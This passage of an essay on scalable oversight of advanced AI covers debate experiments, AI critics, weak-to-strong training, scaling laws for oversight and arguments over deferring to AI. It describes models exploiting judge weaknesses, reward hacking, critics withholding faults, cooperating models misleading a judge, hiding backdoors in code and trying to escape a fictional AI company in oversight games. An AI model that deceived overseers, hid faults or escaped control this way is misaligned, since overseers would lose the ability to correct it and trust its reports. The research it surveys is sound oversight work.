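*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case in which nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The table compares the results with consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The last column gives the change in a score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

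| Debating model | Judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Change from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

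The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly summarised what the critic said. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. The problems had known answers, and the models argued for what they had concluded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model tries to deceive the judge.

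Carro and colleagues had human judges each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. The share of judges who chose the right one of two answers rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards. Consultancy brought no improvement. Debate therefore corrected some mistakes, but it left judges only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

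The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall could have been due to chance. These results matter because developers would mostly have to use AI judges in training, where a model may need far more judgements than people could make.

Training on debates has shown some promise. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way were less likely to find ways of scoring well without doing what their developers intended than models trained in the ordinary way on another model's ratings. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.

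Models may not need to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked together to resolve their disagreements in front of a weaker judge. This method did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Cooperation could be riskier than debate if both models would mislead the judge, because neither would have an incentive to expose the other.

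### Help from AI critics

Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference. One could therefore save computation by having one model answer, another criticise the answer, and a person or weaker model decide.

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies, from 2022 and 2024, in which critiques written by AI helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. A critic can point to a line of a program and give an input that makes it fail, so the person only has to run the program on that input to check the criticism. But the AI critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws will become easier or harder to find as models improve.

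Critics are also much more useful for showing that work is faulty than for showing that it is sound. If a critic reports no fault, the work may be sound, or the critic may have missed a fault or withheld it. A person who can't judge the work directly can't tell which. People can partially test a critic by planting faults in other work and counting how many it reports, but this only measures how well it finds faults that people know how to make.

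### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

A third method tests whether a stronger model can still learn what its overseers meant to teach, despite their mistakes. A small model stands in for people, and a larger one for a superhuman system. Researchers first train the small model to do a task, such as deciding whether a statement is true. The small model then labels new examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers train the larger model on these labels. Finally, they compare the larger model with an identical one trained on correct labels.

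Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the large one would reach 90 percent with correct labels. If the large model reaches 75 percent after learning from the small one, it has recovered half of the difference. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and found that a large model could outperform the small one that supervised it. This is possible because the large model may already have learned what makes statements true, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform.

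The method should work best when the weaker model's mistakes are scattered, because the stronger model then has no pattern of errors to learn. If people consistently rate confident answers too highly, a model trained on their ratings may learn to sound confident. It could even learn to predict what people will believe instead of what is true, and people would have no correct labels with which to detect the difference on questions they get wrong.

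### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get around oversight and the other tries to prevent it. For each game, they gave every model two Elo ratings, one for each role. They compared these with the model's general ability rating from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

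The table shows the estimated success of an overseer that starts 400 points below the system it oversees. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent scores about 9 percent of the available points on average.

| Game | What happens | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks one | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find a secret enemy who is removing them one by one | 13.5% |
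| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model tries to escape from a fictional AI company while the overseer tries to stop it | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is by far the highest of the four, but it is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. All four rates would fall further with a larger gap between overseer and system, although debate's can't fall much below 50 percent.

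The games differed in which side gained more from general ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were much better attackers but only slightly better overseers. The attackers improved mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working faults were no harder to detect.

These figures are estimates from lines fitted to the results, and the models were playing roles assigned by the researchers. A model told to hide a fault may do so less skilfully than one with its own reasons for hiding it. The hidden faults were also simpler than real ones, and many would have been obvious to a person. The success rates therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts, but they can be used to calculate what happens when several overseers work in a chain.

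### Building a chain of trusted overseers

In such a chain, people check a model slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trust that model, they use it to help check a more capable one, and so on. Each step is small, but all of them must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer. The table divides this gap into equal steps and applies the Elo formula to them, first in a game that favours neither side and then in one where an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability.

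| Steps in the chain | Even game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 80% |

In the even game, adding steps makes success less likely, because each step is another chance to fail. In the game that favours the overseer, two steps are best. The chain helps much more when the gap is larger. If the final system is 2,000 points ahead, a single overseer in the favourable game succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, while a chain of ten steps succeeds 39 percent of the time.

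Developers would also have to repeat the process for every new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small risk adds up. If each round has a 10 percent chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after seven rounds.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. In a real chain, an early overseer with a hidden fault could pass it on to every later one, and the people at the bottom would see only favourable reports. Overseers may also be losing some of the evidence they need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor the most advanced models are weakening.

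Some of the people closest to this work doubt it is on schedule. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

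### Limiting systems to work people can check

People could refuse to use a system's best work if they can't oversee it. For software, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that computers run every check that can be automated, while agents suggest changes to important decisions and accountable people make the final choice. People would then focus on the few decisions rather than the many individual changes. This fits the finding that users of coding agents reject plans far more often than single actions.

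In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a broader limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, makes a related demand that progress in AI must not make systems harder for people to examine.

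Under these limits, people would lose some of the benefits of AI in the areas where it has the most to offer. The limits would also be hard to apply, since a task can look easy to check until somebody finds a fault that everyone else missed. There is also no agreed measure of how far a system's abilities exceed people's.

### Slowing development

Others want to slow the development of stronger systems, which would give researchers time to find better methods of oversight, rather than just time to study the work of one paused system. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control.

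The petition calls for international tools because a company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind. Slower development would help only if oversight improved in the meantime. Some of the delay would be wasted if researchers need the most capable models to study how to oversee them. But the experiments on debate and AI critics show that researchers can learn a good deal by pairing weaker models with stronger ones.

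### Deferring to better judgement

The remaining option is for people to hand some decisions over to AI because it decides better. In November 2026 this became a public dispute between leaders of AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Amodei's remarks that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

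Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have control over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good.

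Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving them up would be more efficient. According to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

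The leaders all say that people should stay in control, and their companies are all building systems that do more and more work without people. They disagree mainly about how much of that work amounts to giving up control.

People who favour deferring to AI often use the example of self-driving cars. If AI drivers cause fewer deaths, insisting on human drivers means more people die. This argument is strong, but it depends on the fact that anyone can count crashes. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, equally dangerous AI drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without one. People can therefore become confident in the cars without understanding how they drive.

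Decisions about war, the economy or how to train the next AI system don't provide a track record for judging an AI, because they are rare and different from one another, and people may disagree for decades about whether they turned out well. A good record on millions of small decisions is only weak evidence about a few enormous ones, especially if a system might behave differently when more is at stake. Deferring to AI doesn't avoid this problem, because people still need some evidence that its judgement is better.

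People already defer to doctors and engineers whose work they can't judge, but they can ask for a second opinion from someone trained elsewhere, and sue or dismiss an expert who fails them. Ten copies of one AI model would probably all give the same opinion. Whether people can reverse the decision to defer also matters. A government that lets AI set the timing of traffic lights can change its mind next week, but it may not be able to once its own experts have lost their skills.

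That kind of dependence could develop without anyone choosing it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If AI completes enough separate tasks from beginning to end, the distinction Amodei draws between doing work and governing may become hard to make.

### Can groups, tools and time close the gap?

An optimist might reply that overseers will have colleagues, AI tools and as much time as they need, and that people have often come to understand things that at first seemed beyond them.

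Groups of judges seem to help. Carro and colleagues found that with a weighted vote among human judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before a debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any multi-judge method they tried. If judges who are right 57.6 percent of the time made independent mistakes, a majority vote of 101 of them would be right about 94 percent of the time. But they would all have read the same debate, so one clever argument could mislead most of them. In panels of similar judges, those who started in the minority with the right answer tended to abandon it more often than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern was reversed in varied panels, so choosing different kinds of judges may help more than adding more of the same kind.

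Tools such as tests, formal checks and AI critics can extend what a group can judge. Overseers can act on a fault found by an AI critic without trusting the critic, as long as they can confirm the fault themselves. But they have to trust its report when it finds no faults, which is the result they most need before they let a system act.

Time helps when people can use it to break an argument into steps they recognise as right. Mathematicians may eventually understand the whole Riemann proof this way, but they have a fixed statement to study, and a computer has already confirmed that it is true. The engineers reviewing the power grid would have neither advantage. They could build a trial version in one town to reveal common faults. But a fault with a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing each day would have a 69 percent chance of staying hidden for a whole year.

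The systems also change while people study them. If overseers need a year to master a model's methods, and its developer releases a stronger model every few months, each model will be out of use before the overseers understand it.
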